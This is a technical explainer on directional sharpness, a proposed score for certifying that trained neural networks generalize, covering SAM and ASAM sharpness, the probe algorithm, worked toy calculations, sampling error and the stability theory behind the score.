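# Certifying machine learning models by directional sharpness

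## Sharpness, generalization and what a certificate states

Directional sharpness is a score for a trained machine learning model. A program computes it by running the model through a few extra training steps and measuring how much the steepness of its error on the training data fluctuates during them. Each step finds nearby weights where the error is higher and uses the slope there to adjust the model. In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) proposed a low score as evidence that a model generalizes, meaning that it performs well on data outside its training set. They also described how a company could prove its model's score to a customer or a regulator while keeping the training data secret. The proposal builds on a long, unsettled debate about whether "flat" solutions generalize better than "sharp" ones.

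### The loss surface and the generalization gap

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights and written together as w. For each training example (an input with its correct answer), a loss function gives a number that is small when the model's answer is good and large when it is bad. The training loss, L(w), is the average of these numbers over all N training examples. With the data fixed, L defines a surface over the space of possible weights, called the loss surface. For a network with two weights, this is a landscape of hills and valleys. Real networks have millions of weights, so we can't picture the surface, but the same geometry applies. Training is a search for a low point on it.

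The gradient, ∇L(w), is the list of slopes at a point, one for each weight. It points in the direction of steepest climb, and its length, or norm, measures the steepness. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives, which describe how quickly the slopes change as the weights move. At the bottom of a valley the gradient is zero, so distinguishing a narrow valley from a wide one requires the Hessian. Computing the exact gradient requires a pass through the whole dataset, so in practice each training step uses a noisy estimate from a mini-batch, a small random sample of B examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeats this step, moving a little way downhill each time.

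A good model has a low expected loss on new data from the same source as its training data. A low training loss doesn't guarantee this, because a large network can memorize its training examples. The generalization gap is the expected loss on new data minus the training loss. Experimenters know the source only through samples, so they can't compute the gap exactly and instead estimate it as the loss on a held-out test set minus the training loss. A small gap indicates a good model only when the training loss is also low, because a model that guesses at random does equally badly on training data and new data and so has almost no gap.

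### Why test accuracy and proven bounds fall short

The obvious check is accuracy on a test set, and under good conditions it is hard to beat. Suppose a classifier gets 4.7% of 10,000 test images wrong. If those images come from the right source and were not used in training, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the true error is below 6% with 95% confidence.

Test accuracy can fail to reveal a faulty model. Tan and colleagues point out that test sets contain wrong labels and can miss the ways in which real-world data differ from them. A backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a hidden trigger is present, does not affect accuracy on clean images. Whoever picks the test set can also skew the result. In one of their experiments, Tan and colleagues trained a sound model on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a faulty one on the same photographs with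 a tenth of the labels wrong. They then chose 100 test images on which both models scored 90%. On the full test set, the sound model scored 88% and the faulty one 75%. A random draw of 100 images would rarely raise the faulty model's score that much, since 15 points is about three and a half standard errors. The example therefore mainly shows the risk of a hand-picked test set, and less the risk of a small one.

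A generalization bound is a theorem from learning theory that guarantees a model's performance without a test set. It states that, with high probability over the draw of the training data, the model's expected loss is at most its training loss plus a term for its complexity. For large networks, the complexity term tends to dominate the bound. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) describes most such bounds as vacuous (guaranteeing nothing better than random guessing), impossible to compute, or valid only for an altered version of the model. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) extends the point to large language models, which have too many weights, often billions, for classical complexity measures to give useful bounds.

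Part of the difficulty is permanent. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on every formula that estimates the true error from only the training set and the finished model. When a family of models is rich enough relative to the data, no such formula is accurate to better than about one eighth for all training algorithms and all data sources. The failure affects at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and source. Gastpar and colleagues argue that the theorem covers sharpness measures, but they acknowledge that other researchers read it more narrowly. Directional sharpness depends on the training set, the weights and a public random seed, so the theorem also covers it on Gastpar and colleagues' reading. If directional sharpness works, it does so because of regularities in the data and training methods that people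 use in practice.

Bounds for smaller image classifiers have improved a good deal since Tan and colleagues dismissed them as too loose. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train the network five more times, leaving out a different fifth of the data each time. On the left-out examples, they measure how often a nearest-neighbour rule applied to the network's last hidden layer gets the label wrong, and how often the rule disagrees with the network. To these two rates they add the rate at which the networks trained on four-fifths of the data disagree with the one trained on all of it, measured on unlabelled inputs. With a statistical margin added for each term, the sum is a proven upper bound on the full network's error.

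| Network and dataset | Test error | Proven ceiling | Source of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5.8% | 17.4% | Bazinet and colleagues |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 4.7% | 13.0% | Göring and colleagues |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 21.2% | 51.1% | Göring and colleagues |
| Small vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 37.1% | 99.3% | Göring and colleagues |

The upper bounds on error for CIFAR-10 are informative. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the bound for ResNet-18 is half, compared with a measured error of about a fifth, and the bound for the transformer is nearly 100%. The method requires access to the training data and enough compute for five extra training runs. It covers only errors on ordinary inputs, so a backdoored model could pass.

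### From worst-case sharpness to SAM sharpness

Sharpness comes from a different intuition, about how precisely a model's weights must be specified. If a model sits in a broad basin of the loss surface, small changes to its weights hardly matter, so a few digits per weight are enough to describe it. A model with such a short description can't memorize much of its data. In a narrow basin, the weights must be specified much more precisely, which looks more like memorization.

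Worst-case sharpness puts a number on this. It is the largest rise in training loss from any weight change ε of size at most ρ:

worst-case sharpness = max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) − L(w)

In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) proved a theorem relating this quantity to generalization. Under some technical conditions, the expected loss on new data is at most the worst training loss within distance ρ of the current weights, plus a term that grows with the size of the weights. They treated the theorem as a reason to look for flat regions during training rather than as a usable guarantee, and replaced its second term with an ordinary penalty on large weights.

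Finding the true maximum in a space of millions of dimensions is hopeless, so they approximated. For a small change, the loss is nearly linear:

L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + ε · ∇L(w)

Among all changes of length ρ, the product ε · ∇L(w) is largest when ε points along the gradient, that is, when ε = ρ∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖. Substituting that back in gives a rise of

SAM sharpness = ρ‖∇L(w)‖

The name comes from a training method called sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). Each SAM step computes a gradient on a mini-batch, moves the weights a distance ρ uphill along it, and computes a second gradient there. It then returns to the starting weights and steps downhill using the second gradient. This doubles the computation per step. Foret and colleagues found ρ = 0.05 a good default, and in one of their comparisons SAM cut a network's test error on CIFAR-10 from 2.2% to 1.6%.

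A toy network has one weight in each of two layers and should turn the input 1 into the output 1. Its output is w₁w₂ and its loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)². *A Universal Class of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms* (Tahmasebi, Soleymani and colleagues, 2024) also uses this function as an example. At w = (1, 1.1), the output is 1.1 and the loss is 0.01. The gradient is (0.22, 0.20), with norm 0.297, so with ρ = 0.05 the SAM sharpness is 0.0149. The true worst-case rise in loss is 0.0208. The SAM estimate is lower because it ignores the loss's upward curvature at this point.

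The shortcut fails completely at an exact minimum because the gradient there is zero. At (1, 1), for example, the SAM sharpness is zero, although a change of size 0.05 can raise the loss by 0.0052. A network that has fitted its training data almost perfectly can therefore look flat on the full dataset regardless of the curvature around it.

### The rescaling objection

A more basic problem affects both worst-case sharpness and the shortcut. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) looked at networks built from rectifiers, units that pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying a rectifier's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. So if all the weights in one layer are multiplied by some positive α and the next layer's are divided by α, the network's output stays the same for every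 input, and so does its generalization gap. But the loss surface around the new weights has a different shape, because the first layer's gradient shrinks by a factor of α and the second layer's grows by the same factor.

In their argument about worst-case sharpness, they shrink the first layer until its norm equals ρ and enlarge the second to compensate. A change of size ρ can then set the whole first layer to zero, which leaves a network that gives the same answer to every input. The worst loss within distance ρ is therefore at least as high as the loss of the best constant answer, however well the original network generalizes.

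The toy network shows the effect on a small scale. Multiplying w₁ by 4 and dividing w₂ by 4 leaves the output at 1.1:

| Weights | Loss | Worst-case sharpness | SAM sharpness | ASAM sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.1) | 0.01 | 0.0208 | 0.0149 | 0.0156 |
| (4, 0.275) | 0.01 | 0.0804 | 0.0401 | 0.0156 |

Certification raises the opposite concern, since a dishonest provider would want to make a bad model look flat. Moving scale between two rectifier layers can do this only to a limited extent. If the two layers' gradients have norms g₁ and g₂, the squared norm after rescaling by a factor α is g₁²/α² + α²g₂², which is never less than 2g₁g₂. Other designs have no such lower bound. Dinh and colleagues show that under weight normalization, where the network uses only the direction of a stored weight vector, lengthening the vector can make any minimum look as flat as one likes. They expect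 much the same of batch normalization, which standardizes the signals inside a network and is used in the VGG networks that Tan and colleagues tested.

The last column of the table is the remedy. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, measure each weight's change relative to the size of that weight, so that a weight of 4 may move four times as far as a weight of 1. The first-order version, ASAM sharpness, multiplies each slope by the size of its weight before taking the norm:

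ASAM sharpness = ρ‖ |w| × ∇L(w) ‖, multiplying weight by weight

At (1, 1.1) the products are 1 × 0.22 and 1.1 × 0.20. At (4, 0.275) they are 4 × 0.055 and 0.275 × 0.80. All four equal 0.22, so the two scores agree. The general proof uses the same cancellation. Multiplying a weight by some factor also multiplies the range over which it may move by that factor, so the set of reachable losses does not change. Tan and colleagues use ASAM sharpness by default at each step of their own score.

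The repair has limits. Kwon and colleagues add a small constant to each weight's size to keep the calculation stable, which makes the invariance approximate. With a constant of 0.01, the two toy scores differ by about 1%. Bias terms, the constants that a network adds inside each layer, need separate treatment. Tahmasebi and colleagues also note that the method handles only scaling, whereas Dinh and colleagues' objection extends to any change of coordinates on the weights.

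*Relative Flatness and Generalization* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2020) tries a different repair. It combines the curvature of a single layer with the size of its weights, and proves a link to generalization if the training data are representative and labels rarely change close to a training example. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports synthetic tasks in which both sharp and flat models generalize perfectly. So ASAM sharpness prevents one known way of changing the number without changing the model, but experiments still have to test whether the number predicts generalization.

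### Two meanings of "certificate"

In robustness research, a certificate is a proof that a model's prediction for a particular input cannot change under any perturbation within a stated size, called the radius. If a classifier labels a photograph "stop sign" and the certified radius is 0.5, no pixel alteration smaller than 0.5 will produce a different label, including alterations that nobody has thought of.

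For Tan and colleagues, a certificate is a proof that a score is at or below a public threshold τ. Anyone with the model's weights, its training set and a public random seed could compute the score. The proof is zero-knowledge, meaning that it cryptographically proves a statement without revealing anything else, so the verifier never sees the training data. If τ is 2, a valid proof establishes that the provider holds a model and a committed dataset that together give a score of 2 or less. It does not establish that the generalization gap is below any particular figure, or that any prediction will stay the same when an input changes.

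They proposed directional sharpness for this second purpose, as evidence of generalization. They acknowledge that the cryptographic proof verifies only the value of the score, and that the link between the score and generalization rests on their experiments and a partial theory. This distinction is easy to miss, especially because Göring and colleagues, like Bazinet and colleagues, also use "certificate" for their proven upper bounds on test error, which do concern generalization directly.

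### An earlier "directional sharpness"

The term "directional sharpness" was already in use. Pan and Li (2023), in *Toward Understanding Why Adam Converges Faster Than SGD for Transformers*, defined it as the curvature of the loss along the direction in which an optimizer is about to move. This is vᵀHv, where H is the Hessian and v is a vector of length 1 in that direction. At (1, 1) in the toy network, this curvature is 4 if both weights grow together and 0 if one grows while the other shrinks by the same amount. High curvature along the chosen direction forces an optimizer to take small steps. In a machine translation experiment, Pan and Li measured 8.67 along SGD's direction and 0.25 along that of Adam, which adapts its step size for each weight. They offered this difference as a reason why Adam trains transformers faster. They studied training speed and explicitly set generalization aside.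 Tan and colleagues' score is a different quantity that requires no Hessian and describes how a finished model responds to a series of steps.

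## How the score is computed

Static sharpness is any sharpness measure taken once, at the final weights. When measured over the whole training set, it can come out low because the slopes for different examples cancel in the average, or because the model sits in a small flat region next to a steep one. Tan and colleagues therefore measure sharpness several times, each time on a fresh mini-batch, and adjust the weights by one SAM step between measurements. This sequence of steps is the probe. Some evidence already favoured small batches, since Foret and colleagues had computed sharpness separately on groups of m training examples and found that it predicted the generalization gap better as m got smaller.

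### The algorithm

The program takes the trained weights w₀, the training set, a public random seed r and a configuration. The configuration sets the number of steps T, the mini-batch size B, the loss function, the sharpness formula, the update rule and the statistic that produces the final score. By default, T = 10, B = 16, the step size η is 0.0001, the radius ρ is 0.05, and the sharpness formula is ASAM sharpness.

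For each step t from 0 to T − 1, the program does the following:

1. It draws a mini-batch of B training examples, using r and t to choose them. Anyone with the same seed and dataset gets the same batch.
2. It computes the loss of the current weights on this batch, written L_t.
3. It computes the sharpness on the same batch, written s_t.
4. It adds the weights, the batch, s_t and L_t to a running record.
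5. It updates the weights with one SAM step on the same batch.

After the last step, the program computes the statistic from the record. It uses the altered weights only for the measurement and assigns the score to w₀.

In symbols, the update in step 5 is

w_{t+1} = w_t − η ∇L_t( w_t + ρ ∇L_t(w_t) / ‖∇L_t(w_t)‖ )

For the toy network with loss (w₁w₂ − 1)², suppose the program starts at (1, 1.1), where the gradient is (0.22, 0.20). It moves a distance of 0.05 in the direction of this gradient to (1.037, 1.134), where the gradient is (0.398, 0.364). It then returns to (1, 1.1) and subtracts 0.0001 times the second gradient, which gives (0.99996, 1.09996). The temporary uphill move is more than 900 times as long as the permanent move.

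The program measures s_t before each update, so s₀ describes the trained model itself and the final update does not affect the score. A ten-step probe therefore covers the original weights and nine slightly altered versions. Measuring s_t needs no extra gradient, because the SAM step uses the same one for its uphill move.

Reproducing a score requires settling some further details. Tan and colleagues specify ASAM sharpness for the measurement but describe the update only as "SAM-style". If they use the ASAM update, a radius of 0.05 is small compared with the 0.5 that Kwon and colleagues used to train with ASAM on CIFAR-10; they used 0.05 for SAM. Tan and colleagues also do not say whether batch normalization in the probe uses averages from the current mini-batch or from the whole of training. The two modes give different losses and gradients on 16 images. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019),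 in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, avoided this problem by folding the normalization into the weights before taking any measurements.

### The fluctuation statistic

The default statistic uses only s_t and L_t from the record. For each step, the program divides the squared sharpness by the batch loss, adds a small positive constant ε and takes the logarithm. The score is the standard deviation of the T logarithms:

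directional sharpness = Std of log(s_t² / L_t + ε) over t = 0, …, T − 1

The table below works through five steps with invented numbers, taking ε as negligible. The two models have the same average batch loss, 0.0108, and the same average sharpness, 0.020.

| Step | Steady: L_t | s_t | s_t²/L_t | log | Erratic: L_t | s_t | s_t²/L_t | log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.0400 | −3.22 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | −6.91 |
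| 1 | 0.014 | 0.028 | 0.0560 | −2.88 | 0.0300 | 0.0600 | 0.1200 | −2.12 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.0180 | −4.02 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | −7.60 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0.0480 | −3.04 | 0.0025 | 0.0035 | 0.0049 | −5.32 |
| 4 | 0.010 | 0.016 | 0.0256 | −3.67 | 0.0200 | 0.0350 | 0.0613 | −2.79 |

The steady model's logarithms have a mean of −3.36, and their squared deviations from it add up to 0.88. Dividing by T − 1 = 4 and taking the square root gives a score of 0.47. The erratic model's squared deviations add up to 23.66, which gives a score of 2.43.

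The other common convention divides by T instead of T − 1 and would give 0.42 and 2.18. Tan and colleagues do not say which one they use. The choice does not affect comparisons between two models with the same number of steps, because it changes both scores by the same factor. It does matter when checking a score against a fixed threshold, since it shifts a five-step score by 12% and a ten-step score by 5%.

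Real scores can be higher than these. Tan and colleagues report scores of 1.123 for a VGG-16 image classifier trained with SAM and 5.711 for one trained with SGD. If the logarithms are natural, the ratio s_t²/L_t typically differs from its usual value by a factor of about 3 for the SAM network and about 300 for the SGD network. For ten numbers to have a standard deviation of 5.711, the largest must exceed the smallest by at least 10.8. With natural logarithms, this means that the SGD network's ratio on one mini-batch was at least 50,000 times its ratio on another.

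### Why the formula divides by the loss

Tan and colleagues use the division because they found that the raw sharpness values were sensitive to the overall scale of the loss, which differs between models and datasets, and that the ratio was "slightly more correlated" with generalization. But the logarithm already accounts for a constant scale, because doubling the loss function doubles every s_t and so adds the same amount to every log s_t², with or without the division. The division can change the effect of differences in loss between mini-batches of the same model. In the invented example, leaving it out would raise the scores from 0.47 and 2.43 to 0.67 and 4.24.

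The toy network suggests a better argument for using the ratio of squared sharpness to loss. SAM sharpness is zero at an exact minimum, and it drops from 0.0149 at (1, 1.1) to 0.0014 at (1, 1.01). The loss also drops, by a factor of 100, but the ratio barely changes, from 0.0221 to 0.0202. At the bottom of a parabolic valley, the ratio equals 2ρ² times the curvature. Dividing by the loss therefore recovers information about curvature that the gradient alone doesn't provide near a minimum.

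The argument works less well for cross-entropy, the loss function that Tan and colleagues' image classifiers use. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. When that probability rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, the loss falls by a factor of about 100. On a parabola the slope would fall by a factor of 10, but here it also falls by a factor of about 100, if the rest of the network responds to its weights as before. The squared slope then falls by a factor of about 10,000, so its ratio to the loss still falls by a factor of about 100.

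So a mini-batch of images that the network has fitted almost perfectly gives a far lower ratio than a mini-batch with one hard image. This may be how real scores get as high as 5.7. It also means that part of a classifier's score reflects how unevenly the loss is spread across training examples rather than the shape of the loss surface. Uneven loss could well be a useful warning sign, since it would appear in a network that has memorized most of its data and fits the rest poorly. But a simpler statistic, the spread of the batch losses alone, might then give much of the same information. Tan and colleagues do not report how the two compare.

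### Constant factors cancel

The score measures how much the sharpness fluctuates and does not depend on its level, as long as ε is negligible. Multiplying every s_t by a constant c adds 2 log c to every logarithm, which shifts the mean by the same amount and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. If the steady model in the table were 100 times as sharp at every step, its average sharpness would be 2.0, compared with 0.020 for the erratic model, but its score would still be better (0.47 compared with 2.43).

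The radius ρ multiplies every s_t, so it drops out of the measurement and affects the score only through the update. For the same reason, a provider cannot improve a score by multiplying the whole loss function by a small number.

The score omits the level of sharpness, which earlier research by Foret et al. and Kwon et al. tied to generalization. Tan et al.'s own stability theorem also limits the level of s_t². A model in a uniformly steep region would score as low as one in a wide, flat basin, although Tan et al. interpret a low score as a sign of the flat basin. Such steep models may be rare in practice, but the formula can't rule them out. A verifier who cares about the level would therefore also need to ask for the average of s_t, which the program has already computed.

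The constant ε makes the cancellation inexact because it changes the logarithms of the smallest ratios most. With ε = 0.001, the erratic model's score drops from 2.43 to 2.00, and the steady model's from 0.47 to 0.45. If a network fit its training data so closely that every ratio fell far below ε, all the logarithms would be nearly equal to log ε, and the score would be close to zero, the best possible value. Tan and colleagues call ε small and give no figure. Their formula adds it after the division, so it doesn't prevent division by zero when a batch loss is exactly zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, that can happen if the network is right and extremely confident on every example in the batch, which is more likely with very small batches.

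### How far the probe moves the weights

Tan and colleagues explain the score by arguing that if the model sits in a narrow pocket, the SAM steps push it onto the steep ground nearby, and the sharpness values become unstable. At the default step size, however, the steps move the model very little. Each update moves the weights by 0.0001 times the norm of a gradient, so ten updates could cover a distance of 0.05, the length of a single uphill move, only if those norms averaged 50 or more.

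To support their explanation, they cite *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Zhou and colleagues trained networks with SGD and switched to SAM near the end. One to five epochs (passes through the training data) of SAM gave almost the same test error as using SAM throughout, and the networks ended up in flatter regions. But with 50,000 images and mini-batches of 16, one epoch is 3,125 steps, while the probe takes only ten.

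The step size matters even more than the number of steps. Zhou and colleagues argue that SAM escapes exponentially fast from a minimum that SGD has found, provided that SAM uses the same step size and batch size as SGD did. In a simplified case with one weight and the full training set, SAM escapes from a minimum with curvature a when

η > 2 / (a(1 + aρ))

With ρ = 0.05 and a step size of 0.1, which is common early in training, SAM escapes a minimum if the curvature is above about 12. With the probe's step size of 0.0001, the curvature has to be above about 620. Foret and colleagues measured a largest curvature of roughly 24 in a network trained without SAM and 1.0 in one trained with it. By this rough calculation, SAM with a step size of 0.1 would leave the first network's minimum, but the probe would not.

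Most of the fluctuation at the default settings probably comes from changing the mini-batch, while the weights barely change. This is uncertain because the loss could curve much more sharply for Tan and colleagues' networks than for Foret and colleagues' network, and it can curve more on 16 examples than on the full dataset. Running the same probe without the updates would test this. If the scores hardly changed, the SAM steps would be unnecessary, and the computation would need half as many gradients. Tan and colleagues do not report such a test.

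A score based on differences between mini-batches could still be a good predictor. Jiang and colleagues trained more than 2,000 networks on CIFAR-10 and measured the variance of the mini-batch gradients at the end of training. Networks with more variance tended to have larger generalization gaps for each of the seven training and design choices that the researchers varied. The researchers interpreted low variance as a kind of flatness. Unlike directional sharpness, their measure depends on the absolute size of the variation, so constant factors do not cancel.

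Tan and colleagues also use a version of the score for a single example. They treat the example as the entire training set and set B = 1. Every step then uses the same data, so any fluctuation must come from the movement of the weights rather than from differences between mini-batches. In the toy network, which has only one training example, ten steps from (1, 1.1) give a score below 0.001. An example that a real network fits well would also score close to zero, because its gradient is tiny and the weights barely move.

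They tested this version by using it to guess whether an image was in the training set, with 1,000 training images and 1,000 new ones. Given a random pair with one image of each kind, the score correctly identified the training image about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. This signal is much weaker than the large differences they report between whole models. The two tasks are too different for this comparison to establish where the score's information comes from, but the result is consistent with most of it coming from the mini-batches.

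### Running time

Tan and colleagues timed the score on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor:

| Measure | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Directional sharpness, B = 8, T = 5 | 0.21 |
| Directional sharpness, B = 16, T = 5 | 0.29 |
| Directional sharpness, B = 8, T = 10 | 0.39 |
| Directional sharpness, B = 16, T = 10 | 0.45 |
| Accuracy on the full test set | 0.92 |
| Worst-case sharpness, adjusted for the size of each weight | 210.32 |

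The headline figures, four times as fast as test accuracy and 1,000 times as fast as worst-case sharpness, are for the smallest probe. At the default settings, the score is about twice as fast to compute as test accuracy and 470 times as fast as worst-case sharpness.

The smallest probe computes 80 per-example gradients (two for each of 40 examples), whereas measuring test accuracy on CIFAR-10 requires running the network on 10,000 images. The difference in time is proportionally smaller than the difference in these counts because a graphics processor handles large batches efficiently but spends much of its time on overhead when a batch is small. Doubling the batch size adds less than 0.1 seconds, while doubling the number of steps adds 0.16 to 0.18 seconds.

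Worst-case sharpness is slow to compute because it requires a search. For this comparison, Tan and colleagues use Jiang and colleagues' method to find the largest change to the weights that keeps training error at or below 10%. For each size of change, the program climbs the loss surface to find a damaging direction, then adjusts the size and tries again.

The score takes half a second less to compute than a test-accuracy check, which gives someone who has the training data little reason to choose it. The small amount of computation matters much more when a provider has to prove every operation cryptographically.

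### Sampling error

A probe with B = 8 and T = 5 uses at most 40 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, or 0.08%. The default settings use at most 160. Changing the seed changes the images and the score, but Tan and colleagues do not report how much the score varies.

If the T logarithms were independent draws from a normal distribution, their standard deviation would have a relative error of about 1/√(2(T − 1)), which is 35% for five steps and 24% for ten. By this rough estimate, with ten steps, the SAM network's score of 1.123 has a standard error of about 0.26, and the SGD network's 5.711 has one of about 1.3. The difference is more than three times its own standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the scores were 1.0 and 1.3 instead, a new seed could easily reverse their order.

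The normal approximation probably gives models with rare problems too favorable a score. Suppose that 1% of a network's training images cause all of its fluctuation. A probe of 40 images has a 67% chance of containing none of them, and the model then looks steady. With 160 images, the chance is still 20%.

These errors partly average out in a study of many networks, so the score can still correlate strongly with generalization overall. A certificate concerns a single network and usually a single seed, so its score has the full error. An auditor with the training data could reduce the relative error from 24% to about 5% by averaging the scores from 22 different seeds, which would take about ten seconds at 0.45 seconds per run.

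## The theory behind the score

Tan and colleagues support directional sharpness with two mathematical arguments. The stability argument is that SAM can run near a good minimum without the loss or the sharpness growing out of control, while near a bad one both may grow. The disagreement argument is that the training examples of a faulty model pull its weights in conflicting directions, and these pulls cancel over the full dataset but not in a small batch. The proofs are correct, but they concern the growth and the level of sharpness, and the default formula for the score removes most of both.

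### How SAM leaves a sharp minimum

The stability argument builds on Zhou and colleagues' account of what SAM does late in training. Their example is a network with two weights, u and v, that outputs tanh(v tanh(ux)), where tanh is an S-shaped curve that passes through zero and levels off at 1 and −1. The network should output 0 when x = 1, and its loss is half the squared output. The loss is zero whenever v = 0, so the minima form a line. The curvature across this line is tanh²(u), which is 0.93 at u = 2 and 0.21 at u = 0.5, so the minima are flatter where u is closer to 0.

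Close to the line, the slope in the v direction is about av, where a is the curvature. Ordinary gradient descent with step size η multiplies v by 1 − ηa at each step. SAM uses the slope measured a little further uphill. In the simplified version that Zhou and colleagues analyse, the uphill move is ρ times the gradient, so SAM multiplies v by 1 − ηa(1 + ρa). In either method, v shrinks if the multiplier lies between −1 and 1, but if it is below −1, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last.

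Suppose that u = 2, η = 2 and ρ = 0.2, where η and ρ are large because this network is so flat. Gradient descent multiplies v by −0.86, so v shrinks. SAM multiplies it by −1.20, so v changes sign and grows by a fifth in size at every step. Away from the line, the surface also slopes in the u direction, which pushes u towards zero, where it is flatter. Once u has fallen to about 1.6, SAM's multiplier is back above −1 and v starts to shrink. SAM then settles in a flatter minimum in the same valley.

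Zhou and colleagues saw the same pattern in real networks. When they switched from SGD to SAM, the training loss at first rose exponentially. The final SAM weights lay in the same valley as the SGD weights, with no ridge in the loss on the straight line between them. The curvature increased towards the SGD end of that line.

The two-weight example shows how SAM moves, but it can't show why flatter minima would generalize better. When v = 0, the output is 0 for every input, whatever u is, so all the minima on the line compute the same function and have the same generalization gap.

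### What counts as stable

Near a minimum w*, Tan and colleagues follow Zhou and colleagues in replacing the network's output f(x; w) with a linear approximation:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w*) + ∇f(x; w*) · (w − w*)

They call w* SAM-stable if there is a constant C such that, from any starting point w₀ close enough for the approximation to hold,

E[L(w_t)] ≤ C · L(w₀) for every t ≥ 0

Here E means the average over the random choice of mini-batches. The loss may rise for a while, but its average never exceeds C times the starting loss.

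With squared loss, the linear approximation turns the loss surface into a bowl with the same curvature everywhere. This makes the mathematics manageable but excludes the situation Tan and colleagues most want to detect, a flat pocket next to steep ground. The theory can distinguish a steep bowl from a shallow one, but it doesn't show that SAM pushes a model out of a flat pocket, which remains their intuition.

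Stability also depends on how SAM is set up. Zhou and colleagues proved that a SAM-stable minimum must satisfy

‖H‖² (1 + ρ²γ‖H‖²/B) ≤ B/(η²γ)

In this formula, ‖H‖ is the square root of the sum of the Hessian's squared entries, which combines the curvature in all directions, and γ describes how closely the gradient noise aligns with the curvature. If a minimum exceeds the limit, the expected loss grows at least exponentially. Setting ρ to zero gives the limit for SGD, which is a little higher. In earlier experiments, SGD tended to end up close to its limit, so Zhou and colleagues concluded that switching to SAM with the same step size and batch size makes the minimum unstable.

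*On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Deng and Pang, 2026) derives a similar limit on the largest curvature in any single direction. This curvature can be at most the cube root of BΓ/(2ρη²), where Γ is an upper bound on the average gradient norm. Deng and Pang also trained 900 networks on CIFAR-100 and found that the largest curvature tended to be smaller when ρ was larger, across the batch sizes and step sizes they tried.

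The table compares these limits for typical training settings (η = 0.1, B = 128) and for the probe's default settings (η = 0.0001, B = 16). Both cases use ρ = 0.05 and, for illustration, set the unknown constants γ and Γ to 1.

| Limit | Kind of curvature | Training settings | Probe settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | All directions combined | 103 | 1,790 |
| Deng and Pang | Largest in one direction | 50 | 2,520 |

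By the first formula, SGD's own limit at the training settings is 113. A minimum with curvature near 113 is barely unstable for SAM at those settings, which is the effect that Zhou and colleagues describe. The theory guarantees that the probe leaves a minimum only if the curvature is about 16 times as high. The exact figures depend on the constants, but by the second formula the probe's limit is 50 times the training limit whatever Γ is. A minimum below a limit isn't necessarily stable, but neither formula, like the earlier one-weight estimate, gives a reason to expect the probe to leave an ordinary SGD minimum.

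### How the loss controls sharpness

To connect stability with sharpness, Tan and colleagues take three assumptions from Zhou and colleagues:

- Smoothness: the curvature never exceeds some constant L_s in any direction.
- The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition: ‖∇L(w)‖² ≥ 2μL(w) for some constant μ > 0. The surface always has a slope wherever there is loss left to remove.
- Noise that shrinks with the loss: the average squared distance between one example's gradient and the full gradient is at most σ²L(w).

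They also assume that the lowest possible loss is zero. Their lemma then states that, at any weights w_t,

2ρ²μ L(w_t) ≤ E[s_t²] ≤ ρ²(2L_s + σ²/B) L(w_t)

where s_t is the SAM sharpness on a random mini-batch.

The proof is short. The gradient on a mini-batch is the full gradient g plus some noise ζ, so s_t² = ρ²‖g + ζ‖². Expanding the square gives ‖g‖² + 2g·ζ + ‖ζ‖², and the middle term averages to zero because the noise has no preferred direction. That leaves

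E[s_t²] = ρ²(‖g‖² + E‖ζ‖²)

Dropping the noise term and applying the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition gives the lower bound. The upper bound needs a limit on ‖g‖². On a smooth surface, a downhill step of 1/L_s times the gradient lowers the loss by at least ‖g‖²/(2L_s). The loss can't fall below zero, so ‖g‖² is at most 2L_s L(w_t). Averaging over B examples divides the noise variance by at least B, which gives the σ²/B term.

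When the loss is a parabola in a single weight and there is no noise, the two bounds both equal the earlier value, 2ρ² times the curvature times the loss. In general, the lemma only guarantees that the squared sharpness lies between two fixed multiples of the loss.

### Theorem 1 and its direction

Theorem 1 has two parts. Part (a) concerns a SAM-stable minimum, where the average loss never exceeds C · L(w₀). Putting that into the upper half of the lemma gives

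E[s_t²] ≤ ρ²(2L_s + σ²/B) · C · L(w₀) for every t

So near a stable minimum, the average squared sharpness stays below a fixed bound. Part (b) covers the case where the average squared sharpness grows at least as fast as α^t for some α > 1. The upper half of the lemma then implies that the average loss grows at least that fast too, so it eventually exceeds any multiple of L(w₀) and the minimum is unstable. Part (b) adds little to part (a), since exponential growth is only one way for the average squared sharpness to exceed the bound.

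Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem proves only that stability implies bounded sharpness, not the converse. The unused lower half of the lemma would supply a partial converse. If the average squared sharpness stayed below a fixed multiple of L(w₀) from every nearby starting point and at every later step, then so would the average loss, and the minimum would be stable.

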